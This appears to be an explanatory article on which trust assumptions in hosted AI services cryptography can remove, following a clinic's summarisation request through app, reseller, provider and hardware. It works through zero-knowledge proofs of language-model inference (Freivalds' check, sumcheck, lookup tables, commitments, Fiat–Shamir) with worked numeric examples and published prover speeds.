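# Which trust assumptions in an AI deployment can cryptography remove?

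## What does a user of a hosted AI model take on trust?

A hosted AI model runs on computers that belong to someone other than its user. The user sends a request over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API, a standard way for one program to call another), and gets a reply. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and returns its replies, and it may or may not be the developer that trained the model.

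Anyone who relies on such a reply also relies on trust assumptions, which are claims the user can't check but must accept as true for some guarantee to hold. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and making tampering visible, can make it possible to check some of these claims and can make others unnecessary. To see which, we need to separate the assumptions, and the easiest way to do that is to follow a single request along its whole route.

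Suppose a doctor at a small clinic finishes a visit, and an app sends the visit note to a hosted model, which summarizes it for the patient's chart. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of the physicians who answered the question said they used AI to generate chart summaries. In the same survey, 86% called data privacy assurances important for bringing AI into their practice.

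### The parties

South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, distinguishes the AI model, a trained mathematical engine, from the AI system, the product that people build around it with interfaces, data pipelines and safety mechanisms. The clinic uses a system, and several firms are usually involved in providing it. The app maker writes the software the doctor uses. A reseller may pass the request on to the provider. The provider runs the model, often on machines rented from a cloud operator, with processors from a chip maker. The model developer trained the model, perhaps a year earlier.

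One company can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot at once. When one company fills several roles, the clinic has fewer firms to trust, but someone must still make each claim about the model true.

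At the other extreme, every role belongs to a different firm. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's machines, while a third adds guardrails and specialist knowledge. Each may see only part of the chain. Even an honest app maker may therefore give the clinic a claim that neither of them can check.

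### Two guarantees

An unauthorized person may read the doctor's note, which is a failure of confidentiality. The clinic may also receive a summary that did not come from the computation it paid for, which is a failure of integrity. A US government standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. For a hosted model, integrity must also mean that the provider carried out the computation it declared, because a cheaper model could have written the summary even if both the note and the summary arrived intact.

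A user can have confidentiality without integrity, or the reverse. With *NanoZK* (2026), a scheme for proving what a language model computed, the user doesn't have to trust the provider about which model runs, but still has to trust it with the readable prompt. By contrast, the US health department, HHS, warns firms that hold patient records that encryption protects data against unauthorised reading but does not maintain its integrity.

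The two failures also differ in what the clinic can do afterwards. If it learns in March that the provider swapped the model in January, it can run January's notes again, but it cannot undo a disclosure of those notes. The provider usually wants confidentiality too, to hide its model and its instructions from the clinic. That rules out the simplest remedy for integrity, which would be to publish everything and let users recompute the answer.

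### One request, layer by layer

The doctor trusts the app to send the note only to the advertised service and to display the reply unaltered. The app maker could break either guarantee, on purpose or through a bug. Data other than the note may also leave the building. South describes health-care tools that draw on a patient's medical records and then search the web or medical databases before they answer.

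Many apps reach the model through a reseller. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) lists AWS Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Replicate among the platforms that offer models through a standard API, and notes that users see neither the weights nor the specific version. A platform that runs the model itself is also the provider. Other resellers, called aggregators, route requests among several providers. The clinic trusts the reseller to forward the note unaltered to the model it names and to keep no copy beyond what the contract allows. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing requests and answers as they pass between firms, considers an intermediary that silently rewrites the request or misstates which model it uses.

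The clinic also trusts the integrity of the system prompt, the instructions that the provider or the app maker places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. It assumes that these instructions match the product's description, for example by asking for a faithful summary that lists all allergies. Whoever writes the prompt could add a line asking for shorter summaries or for praise of one company's drugs, and the doctor might never notice.

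The provider's serving code loads the model, assembles the prompt, runs the computation, and filters and returns the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists cost-saving measures that a client cannot see, including a truncated context window, a reduced reasoning budget, and a cached answer to a similar earlier request. For the clinic, truncation might drop the page that mentions a penicillin allergy, and a cached answer might describe a different patient. The serving code also handles the note in readable form unless some special protection is in place, so the clinic has to trust what the provider says about logs and retention as well.

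The clinic also trusts that the provider is using the weights of the model named on the invoice. Weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, determine what a model computes. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes such model names as claims, since a client normally observes only the response and some metadata that the provider controls. The provider could save money by loading a smaller model, or by rounding the right model's weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Song considers such substitutions undetectable from the visible text alone if the provider makes them only occasionally.

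Even if the model has the right weights, the clinic still trusts that the developer has described the training data accurately and that nobody planted a hidden behaviour during training. The developer could misreport this, and so could the firms that supplied or labelled the data, in which case the developer may be repeating their error in good faith. This is again a question of integrity, but it concerns the training computation, which ended long before the doctor wrote the note.

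The note and the weights are both loaded into the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic. The cloud operator controls the machine, and if the machine is unprotected, an administrator with enough access could copy the note or the weights, or tamper with the run. This is a risk for the clinic and also for a provider that rents its hardware. Both also trust that the chip maker's design computes correctly and keeps each customer's data separate. The summary then returns through the same parties, and each of them could read or change it.

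Contracts and law currently bind the parties in this chain. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a cloud firm that handles patient data for a clinic is a "business associate" with legal duties of its own. The law firm Mintz (2016) reported guidance that extends those duties to cloud firms that business associates hire as subcontractors. The US Department of Health and Human Services applies them even to a firm that stores only encrypted data and holds no key. These rules give every party a reason to comply, but they don't let the clinic check whether each party did.

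### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files that give the same one. If the clinic hashes a note containing "dose 5 mg" and somebody changes it to "dose 50 mg", the altered note will have a different hash. A recipient who has the original hash from a reliable source can detect the change without a copy of the original note.

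A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to a system prompt *m*, the provider picks a long random number *r* and publishes *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function. Including *r* stops outsiders from finding the prompt by hashing likely guesses. If a dispute arises later, the provider can show *m* and *r* to an auditor, who recomputes *c* and checks it against the published value. The provider cannot find a more flattering prompt that produces the same *c*. Song's scheme has the provider commit once to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing each next word. The commitment does not prove that the provider then uses any of them.

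Digital signatures tie a message to the holder of a key. The provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature was made with the private key. If the provider signs the summary together with a hash of the note, and a reseller deletes a line from either, the clinic's check fails. The clinic therefore no longer has to trust the reseller not to alter the text, but it still has to trust the provider. *AEX* concedes that a signature from a dishonest issuer proves only that the issuer signed. Song likewise objects to signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

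A zero-knowledge proof, according to the US standards agency NIST, establishes the truth of a mathematical statement without revealing the information behind it. In a classroom example, Anna is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. Ben claims that they differ. Anna puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks Ben whether she swapped. If the balls were the same colour, Ben could only guess, and his chance of twenty right answers in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After twenty right answers, Anna is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red. Ben is the prover and Anna the verifier, and cryptographers call a proof sound if a false claim has only a tiny chance of getting through. For the clinic, the provider would prove that it knows weights that match its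 published commitment and turn this note into this summary.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on hardware instead. It is an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The hardware provides attestation, a signed statement of which code was loaded there. Before sending the note, the clinic's app could request this statement and stop unless the hash in it matches the published hash of a program that keeps no logs. Song notes that this moves the clinic's trust to the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use, for example.

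The last tool lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. In a toy version, the clinic wants a server to add two test results, 12 and 30. The clinic adds a secret random number to each, 45 to the first and 81 to the second, and sends only the last two digits of each result, 57 and 11. The server returns their sum, 68. The clinic subtracts 26, the last two digits of 45 + 81, and gets 42. Fully homomorphic encryption, as NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)* defines it, extends this from addition to arbitrary functions. A related method, secure multi-party computation, can split the data among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. The clinic in the toy version cannot check the server's answer, so if the server returned 69, the clinic would get 43 without knowing it was wrong. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023)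 accordingly associates multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption with confidentiality, and zero-knowledge proofs with verifying that a computation was correct.

### Narrower assumptions

Each of these tools puts a narrower assumption in the place of a broader one. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, a note on building decentralised systems, counts every trust assumption as a cost that may still be worth paying. To compare the costs one needs some scale, and Vitalik Buterin, in *Proof of Stake*, a collection of essays on blockchains, supplies one. Buterin defines trust as the use of any assumptions about other people's behaviour, and asks first how many people must behave as expected, and out of how many. Applied to the clinic, and running roughly from the least trust to the most, the answers look like this:

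- 0 of N: the clinic checks the claim itself, as when it recomputes a hash.
- 1 of N: several parties check the work, and one honest checker is enough to expose a false result.
- Few of N: a small number of honest people among many must do their part. Buterin puts the correctness of most software here, since somebody has to find the bugs.
- N/2 of N: a majority must be honest, as when the clinic accepts whichever answer most of five providers return.
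- 1 of 1: a single named party must behave, for example the chip maker that guards a signing key.
- N of N: every party must behave, and there is no backup.

Today, the clinic's request is near the bottom of this list. Any one careless or dishonest party on its route can expose the note or spoil the summary.

The scale counts only people, but cryptographic tools also rest on mathematical conjectures, such as that nobody can find two files with the same hash in a feasible amount of time. "0 of N" will therefore usually mean "0 of N, if the conjecture holds". Unlike a person, a conjecture can't be bribed or subpoenaed, but if it is false, it fails for every user at once, and the first person to discover this may keep quiet.

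Buterin also asks what motives the trusted people need, and how much harm results if they fail the user. A missing summary wastes some of the doctor's time, but a wrong one may harm the patient. He warns against perfecting one part of a system while another stays weak. A clinic gains little from a flawless proof about the weights if its app maker can still rewrite the reply. The table shows the trust assumptions before anyone applies a tool.

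| Layer | Claim about it | Party now trusted | At stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | It sends the note only to the advertised service and shows the reply unaltered | App maker | Both |
| Reseller | It forwards note and reply unaltered, uses the model it names and keeps no extra copies | Reseller | Both |
| System prompt | The hidden instructions match the product's description | App maker and provider | Integrity |
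| Serving code | It processes the whole note with the advertised effort, writes a fresh answer and keeps only the stated logs | Provider | Both |
| Weights in use | They belong to the named model, at the advertised precision | Provider | Integrity |
| Training | The data and methods were those the developer describes | Model developer and its data suppliers | Integrity |
| Machine | Nobody with access to it reads or alters what is in memory | Cloud operator | Both |
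| Processor | It computes correctly and keeps customers' data apart | Chip maker | Both |

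## How can a proof show that an answer was computed correctly?

With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider sends a short file with the summary, and the clinic's software checks the file without seeing the model's weights. The method uses algebra and random numbers, and two-row matrices are enough to illustrate most of it.

### The statement

Let *F* be the model's architecture, the public recipe of layers and operations. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output, *W* the weights, and Com(*W*, *s*) a commitment to those weights made with a random string *s*. The provider published the commitment before the clinic sent its note. It now proves this statement:

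> There are weights *W* and a string *s* such that Com(*W*, *s*) equals the published commitment and *F*(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, write the claim as *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*) and call the secret *w* the witness. The input *x* is everything the model reads, including any system prompt. A provider that wants to keep the system prompt secret can commit to that prompt too and treat it as part of the witness.

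The provider has to prove that it *knows* weights that open the commitment and produce *y*, not just that such weights exist. A commitment is much shorter than the weights, so a vast number of other weight files could in principle open it, and some of them might well produce a false *y*, even though nobody can find them. Cryptographers call a proof of this kind an argument of knowledge. It is sound against any provider with realistic computing power.

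### Two origins

The basic protocol is older than language models. In *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) describe a protocol that lets a weak client hand a computation to a server and verify the result. Many earlier interactive proofs needed a prover with enormous computing power. This one needs only an efficient prover, which they call a "muggle", and the client's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input, however long the computation.

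Their protocol suits calculations made of layers of additions and multiplications. Most of a language model's calculations fit that description, but some important functions do not. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) handled those functions in *zkLLM*, which they describe as the first zero-knowledge proof specialised for large language models. In their setting, a regulator questions a company's model, and the company proves that the answers are authentic without revealing the model's weights. They applied it to models with up to 13 billion weights.

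### From decimals to whole numbers

GPUs calculate with floating-point numbers, which they round after nearly every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The algebra of proofs needs exact arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*, where counting past *p* − 1 leads back to 0. A negative number such as −3 becomes *p* − 3.

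Qu and colleagues convert each real number *x* to an integer *q* with the formula *x* = *S*(*q* − *z*), where *S* is a scale and *z* an offset. With *S* = 0.01 and *z* = 0, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an intermediate value of 1.20 becomes 120. Their product is 4,440, in units of 0.0001. To return to units of 0.01, the provider divides by 100 and rounds to 44.

The provider must also prove the rounding, or it could round in any direction it liked. It shows that 4,440 = 100 × 44 + 40 and that the remainder, 40, lies between −50 and 49. A model needs a huge number of these range checks. Qu and colleagues found that the checks slowed the prover enough to make merging neighbouring rounding steps worthwhile.

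The statement is therefore about a model with integer weights. If a provider serves the floating-point original but proves the integer version, the two may produce different words when two candidates are nearly tied. The loss of accuracy can be small. With 12-bit integers, Lagrange Labs' open-source prover *DeepProve* produces results for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that have a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% to the floating-point results. Some developers convert less of the model. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes the company Attestable as saying that it uses 8-bit integers for linear operations and floating point for almost all others.

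### Freivalds' check

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. One matrix holds intermediate values, with a row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the other holds weights. Checking a product by recomputing it takes as much work as the original computation, but in 1979 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check it with much less work.

Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The clinic picks a random vector, say *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

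- *Br* = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- *A*(*Br*) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- *Cr* = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The results match, so the product passes. If the provider had put 51 in place of 50, *Cr* would be (63, 145), and the check would fail.

The check can miss a wrong product for some choices of *r*. With *r* = (1, 0), the clinic would have multiplied the wrong entry by zero and missed the error. If the clinic draws each entry of *r* from 0 and 1, it catches a wrong product at least half the time. If it draws from all *p* elements of the field, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. This is because, if a row of *C* contains an error and every entry of *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies the error, only one of the *p* possible values for that last entry makes the two sides agree.

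Freivalds' check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices, a common size in models with several billion weights, takes 4096³ multiplications by the schoolbook method, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰. Freivalds' check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 × 4096² multiplications, or about 5 × 10⁷, almost 1,400 times fewer.

The clinic still can't use the check in this form, because it would need all of *B*, which holds the provider's secret weights. But it can shrink the check further by weighting the rows at random as well as the columns. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) takes the weightings from powers of one random number *z*. With *z* = 3, the entries of *C* combine to 19 + 3×22 + 9×43 + 27×50 = 1,822. The same weighting turns *A* into the pair (28, 38) and *B* into (23, 31), and 28×23 + 38×31 is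 also 1,822. One equation between two numbers now covers the entire product. Its right-hand side, 28×23 + 38×31, has one term for each column of *A*.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol lets the clinic verify such a sum without adding up the terms. It needs weightings that behave like simple polynomials, so Sun and colleagues use a different rule. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, write *A*(*i*, *k*) for an entry of *A*, and extend the notation to any number *u* in the field:

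*A*(*u*, *k*) = (1 − *u*) · *A*(0, *k*) + *u* · *A*(1, *k*)

At *u* = 0 or *u* = 1 this gives back the original entries. The same rule extends *B* and *C* in both directions. If *C* is the true product, then for all *u* and *v*

*C*(*u*, *v*) = *A*(*u*, 0) · *B*(0, *v*) + *A*(*u*, 1) · *B*(1, *v*).

Suppose the clinic picks *u* = 3 and *v* = 2. From the claimed product it gets *C*(3, 2) = 121. The right-hand side is 7×7 + 8×9, also 121, but the clinic cannot compute that without the weights. The provider therefore replaces the column number by a variable *t* and sends the polynomial

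*g*(*t*) = *A*(3, *t*) · *B*(*t*, 2) = (7 + *t*)(7 + 2*t*) = 49 + 21*t* + 2*t*².

The clinic checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 49 + 72 = 121. Then it picks another random number, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 204. If it can reliably learn that *A*(3, 5) = 12 and *B*(5, 2) = 17, it multiplies them, gets 204 again, and accepts.

Suppose the provider cheats by giving 51 instead of 50. The clinic then gets *C*(3, 2) = 127, so the provider needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 127. It might send 52 + 21*t* + 2*t*². At *t* = 5 this gives 207, which doesn't match 12 × 17 = 204. Any false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the true one at no more than two points, so the clinic catches the cheating unless it happens to pick one of those points, which has probability at most 2/*p*.

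For larger matrices the provider and the clinic write the column number in binary and handle one binary digit per round. A sum of 4,096 terms has 12 digits. Let *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₂) be the term with those digits, extended to the whole field as before, and let *H* be the claimed total. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The provider sends *g*₁(*t*), the sum of *f* over all digits except the first, which it replaces by *t*.
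2. The clinic checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *H* and returns a random number *r*₁.
3. The provider fixes the first digit at *r*₁ and sends *g*₂(*t*), in which *t* replaces the second digit. The clinic checks that *g*₂(0) + *g*₂(1) = *g*₁(*r*₁) and returns a random *r*₂.
4. They go on like this to the last digit. The clinic then compares *g*₁₂(*r*₁₂) with the single value *f*(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₂).

A provider that starts with a false total must keep sending false polynomials until a random number falls on a point where the false and true polynomials agree. The chance of this in each round is at most the degree *d* divided by *p*, so the provider's chance of success over *n* rounds is at most *n* × *d*/*p*. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound in a form that allows a different degree in each round.

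Here *n* = 12 and *d* = 2, so the bound is 24/*p*. This is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷⁶ in a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements, but about one in 90 million in a 31-bit field, which is too weak. Designers who calculate in small fields therefore draw the random numbers from a larger field built on the small one.

The clinic receives 12 polynomials with three coefficients each, 36 numbers in all. The provider's extra work for one product grows with the size of the two matrices, and Sun and colleagues note that it is less than the work of multiplying them.

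### Lookup tables for softmax and GELU

Sumcheck handles only additions and multiplications. Language models also use functions that involve exponentials, such as GELU, a smooth curve that damps negative values, and softmax, which turns a row of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1.

For a function with one input, the two sides can agree in advance on a table of all valid input-output pairs. At a scale of 0.01, the GELU table contains the pair (100, 84), since GELU(1.00) is about 0.84. The provider must then prove that every pair it used is in the table, without revealing which ones. The proof merges each pair into a single value, input + α × output, where α is a random number, so the method only needs to handle single values.

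Suppose the table is *T* = (0, 1, 2, 3) and the provider used the values 2, 0 and 2. It counts how often it used each entry, which gives (1, 0, 2, 0). Sun and colleagues rely on the fact that all the used values are in the table exactly when some list of counts makes this equation hold for every *X*:

sum of 1/(*X* + used value) = sum of count/(*X* + table entry)

At *X* = 1, the left side is 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 and the right side is 1 + 2/3, so both are 5/3. If the provider had used a 7, the left side would contain a term 1/(*X* + 7) that no combination of table entries can reproduce. The clinic tests the equation at one random *X*, and the provider proves both sums with sumcheck. The provider has to commit to its values and counts before it learns *X*, because otherwise it could choose false counts that make the equation hold at that one point.

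Accuracy depends on the size of the table. *NanoZK* uses tables with 65,536 entries and measured a mean relative error of 0.026% for GELU. It also found that approximating all layers of a 12-layer model at once gave about three times the error of approximating a single layer.

Softmax is harder because each output depends on the whole row of scores, and no table could list every possible row. Sun and colleagues have the provider subtract a constant from every score in the row so that the exponentials add up to 1 without any division. For the scores 2 and 1, the constant is about 2.313, and the outputs are exp(−0.313) ≈ 0.73 and exp(−1.313) ≈ 0.27. Each exponential now has a single input and can come from a table. The clinic does not need to know how the provider found the constant. Because increasing the constant lowers every output, only one value makes them add up to 1. Rounding forces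 the check to accept sums slightly above or below 1, so a dishonest provider could still shift the outputs slightly.

The exponential's table would also be too large at high precision, so they split each input into digits, look up the exponential of each part, and multiply the results. For example, exp(−2.5) is exp(−2) × exp(−0.5), or about 0.135 × 0.607 = 0.082. Two tables of 256 entries can replace one of 65,536. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes another system that cuts its inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits for the same reason.

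Division and square roots are easier because a correct answer is simple to check. Qu and colleagues let the provider supply the result as "advice". If the provider supplies 5 as the rounded-down square root of 30, the proof only has to show that 5² ≤ 30 < 6².

### From the last layer back to the first

When sumcheck finished in the example above, the clinic still needed two values, *A*(3, 5) and *B*(5, 2). In a real model, *A* holds the intermediate values that enter a layer and *B* holds its weights.

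The value of *A* is a claim about the previous layer's output. The clinic started with the same kind of claim, so the provider can run sumcheck on that earlier layer, which produces another claim one layer further back. This method, from Goldwasser and colleagues, is usually called GKR after their initials. The proof starts at the summary and works back to the note. The clinic has the note, so it can check the last claim itself without seeing any of the intermediate tables.

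Real models complicate this chain. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, often adds a layer's input to its output, so two later steps use the same table and each produces a separate claim about it. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) therefore arranges its proof as a branching network of sumchecks. The original protocol also lets each layer read only from the layer directly before it, so a weight needed in a late layer would have to pass through all the earlier ones. Qu and colleagues use a later variant in which any layer can read the weights directly.

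In *NanoZK*, the provider commits to the intermediate values at every boundary between layers and proves each layer separately, so it can work on all the proofs in parallel. The clinic checks that the commitment at the end of each layer is the same as the one at the start of the next. The chance of error adds up across layers, but *NanoZK* puts the total at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model.

### Opening the weight commitment

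The clinic also needs the value of *B*, a single number computed from a whole table of weights. A polynomial commitment lets the provider commit to the table once and later prove the value of the table's extension at a point the clinic chose. The clinic learns only this value. With the simple hash commitment from the previous section, the provider would have to reveal every weight. If the provider had swapped in a smaller model, it could not open the published commitment to the values that its false computation needs.

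Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that designers can choose the commitment scheme largely independently of the rest of the proof. Each family of commitment schemes has its own assumptions.

Many current systems make commitments using elliptic curves. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the number from the result is infeasible on ordinary computers. The assumption that it is infeasible is called the discrete logarithm assumption. Sun and colleagues use one such scheme, Hyrax. The size of a Hyrax commitment to a table and the time to check an opening grow with the square root of the number of entries. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, that square root is 4,096.

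KZG, another elliptic-curve scheme, has shorter openings but needs a trusted setup, in which somebody picks secret numbers, publishes values derived from them, and erases the secrets. Anyone who keeps the secrets can open commitments to false values. On Buterin's scale, a setup by one firm is "1 of 1". A joint ceremony improves this to "1 of N", because only one participant needs to erase its share. In the version that Liang and colleagues use, an opening for a 4096 by 4096 table takes 1,184 bytes. Benno and colleagues accepted a trusted setup because short openings suit checks on a blockchain.

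Hash-based schemes spread the data out with an error-correcting code and hash the result into a tree whose root serves as the commitment. They rely only on a secure hash function and need no secret setup, but their proofs tend to be larger. Lattice-based schemes, which Xia and colleagues call an emerging alternative, assume that certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard to solve.

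| Commitment scheme | What it assumes | Secret setup | Against quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (Hyrax) | Discrete logarithms are hard | No | Breaks |
| Elliptic curve with pairings (KZG) | A related, stronger assumption | Yes | Breaks |
| Hash-based | The hash function is secure | No | Plausibly holds |
| Lattice-based | Certain lattice problems are hard | Depends on the design | Plausibly holds |

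A provider with a large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms and use them to forge openings. The computer would not expose the weights behind an old Hyrax commitment, because the random string in that commitment makes every possible table of weights equally likely.

Hiding the weights takes another step, because the sumcheck messages can leak information about them, so a sound proof may not be zero-knowledge. In the example, the provider sent 49 + 21*t* + 2*t*². A clinic that could work out the factor 7 + *t* from its own input could divide by it to get 7 + 2*t*, which depends only on the weights. Benno and colleagues therefore have the provider send commitments to the coefficients instead of the coefficients. The provider then combines the real proof with a random dummy and proves that the clinic's checks would have succeeded.

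### Removing the conversation

So far the clinic has had to answer every message with a fresh random number. That means it would have to stay online throughout, and the finished exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because the two sides could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the clinic's random numbers with the output of a hash function. At each round the provider hashes the statement, the commitments and all the messages so far, and uses the result as the next challenge. It cannot predict the hash before it has settled on its message, so it faces much the same obstacle as before. The whole exchange becomes one file, which the clinic, its insurer or a court can check years later by recomputing the hashes. Qu and colleagues produce a 101 KB file this way. They contrast it with a family of interactive systems that cannot use this transform and that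 exchange gigabytes for each proof.

Liang and colleagues stress that each challenge must depend on the entire preceding transcript. For example, if the provider left the claimed output *y* out of the hash, it could learn the challenges and then search for a false *y* that fits them.

The transform also requires a smaller chance of error. In the game with the coloured balls, Ben had one chance in a million of fooling Anna, and he had to try it in front of her. If a hash replaced her coin tosses, he could try a million variations in private and show her only the one that worked. Designers therefore aim for error probabilities around 2⁻¹²⁸. The security argument also relies on an idealisation called the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, although no real hash function fully meets that standard.

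### When the weights are public

Many developers publish their weights, and anyone may run such a model or sell access to it. Because *W* is no longer secret, the statement is simply that *F*, with this particular file of weights, turns *x* into *y*. The commitment doesn't have to hide anything, and anyone can check whether it belongs to the named model by recomputing it from the published file. If the weights are secret, the clinic needs somebody else to vouch for that.

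Public weights also let the clinic use Freivalds' check directly. The clinic can pick a secret *r* and compute *Br* once, before it sends any requests. In the example, *Br* = (17, 23). If the provider later claims that (1, 2) times *B* is (19, 22), the clinic multiplies (19, 22) by *r* and (1, 2) by *Br*, and gets 63 both times. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this check takes 8,192 multiplications, while computing the row takes nearly 17 million. The clinic must keep *r* secret, because a provider that knew it could choose errors that cancel out. The clinic would also have to receive the intermediate values at every layer.

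A clinic that cannot store the weights can still rely on a commitment to them. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, report that a client can use Meta's open model Llama 2-70B with 179 MB of local storage, compared with the 140 GB needed to run the model locally.

Liang and colleagues reduce the clinic's work in another way. The clinic hands some of the computationally demanding public calculations to a separate worker, but must then assume that the worker and the provider do not collude. Their proof also covers only the additions and multiplications in a specially designed model, and relies on the results of the other operations being correct.

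### Proving the whole answer at once

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through its layers to score every possible next token, then adds one to the text. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and *zkLLM* and *zkGPT* each prove a single forward pass. For longer outputs, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) considers verifying each step separately and checking that the steps came in the right order.

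Suppose the note has 500 tokens and the summary has 100. If each proof covers the whole text so far, the first covers 500 tokens, the next 501, and the last 599, for a total of 54,950. Providers avoid the repeated work by storing earlier results in memory, but then the proof must show that each value read from memory is the one written there before.

However, the provider already has the full summary when it starts on the proof. Transformers that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so the scores after token 520 are the same whether or not tokens 521 to 600 are present. One forward pass over the first 599 tokens therefore gives the scores for all 100 steps. The provider proves that pass, which covers 599 token positions instead of 54,950, and then proves that the token that came next at each of the 100 positions had the highest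 score.

In *DeepProve*, the paper behind Lagrange Labs' software, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to certifying the output sequence. They reject the step-by-step alternatives because a proof would either grow with the square of the text's length or have to model the computer's memory, which takes a lot of computation. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses the same observation without producing a proof for each answer. Its verifiers rerun the model instead, and once they have the whole output, they can process it in one pass.

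*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) extends the method to AI agents, which alternate between writing text and calling outside tools. One forward pass covers the model's part of the entire transcript, and separate proofs cover the tool results. The scheme sets the scale for converting decimals to integers from the weights alone. If the scale depended on the whole text, later tokens would change how earlier ones were rounded, and the single pass could disagree with the original run.

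Checking for the highest score works only if the provider always picks the top token. Many services instead pick the next token at random, giving likelier tokens a higher chance. The statement being proved must then include the source of the randomness, for example a seed that the provider committed to before it saw the note. Otherwise the provider could generate many summaries with the right model, send the one it liked best, and still prove that the model had produced it.

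## What do proofs of inference cost, and what do they leave unproved?

Proving that a model produced an answer has become much faster since 2024, but it still takes far more computation than producing the answer. *zkLLM* (2024) takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights. Proving an answer takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

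### Published speeds

Most of the figures below come from the systems' own developers.

| System | Date | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size and time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 2.6 | Under 200 KB |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | About 1.5, assuming a 32-token input | 101 KB |
| NanoZK | March 2026 | One block of GPT-2's width | GPU (projected) | None for a whole model; 68 seconds per block | About 22 ms for one part of a block |
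| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 | 13 to 18 MB; 1 to 3.7 s |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB; 0.16 to 0.65 s |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores | 110 | 18.8 MB; 17 s |

DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a small Google model. Its developers reach 1,855 tokens a minute by splitting the work among several machines. Xia and colleagues reran DeepProve on their own server in one of the published configurations and got 57 tokens a minute, compared with the 64 its developers reported. Xia's team could not get it to prove inference for a model with 7 billion weights in any configuration they tried.

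The NanoZK row is a projection. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NanoZK's developers measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, while GPT-2 uses 768. Proving the attention step alone took 0.9 seconds at width 16 and 184 seconds at width 256, about 200 times longer for a model 16 times wider.

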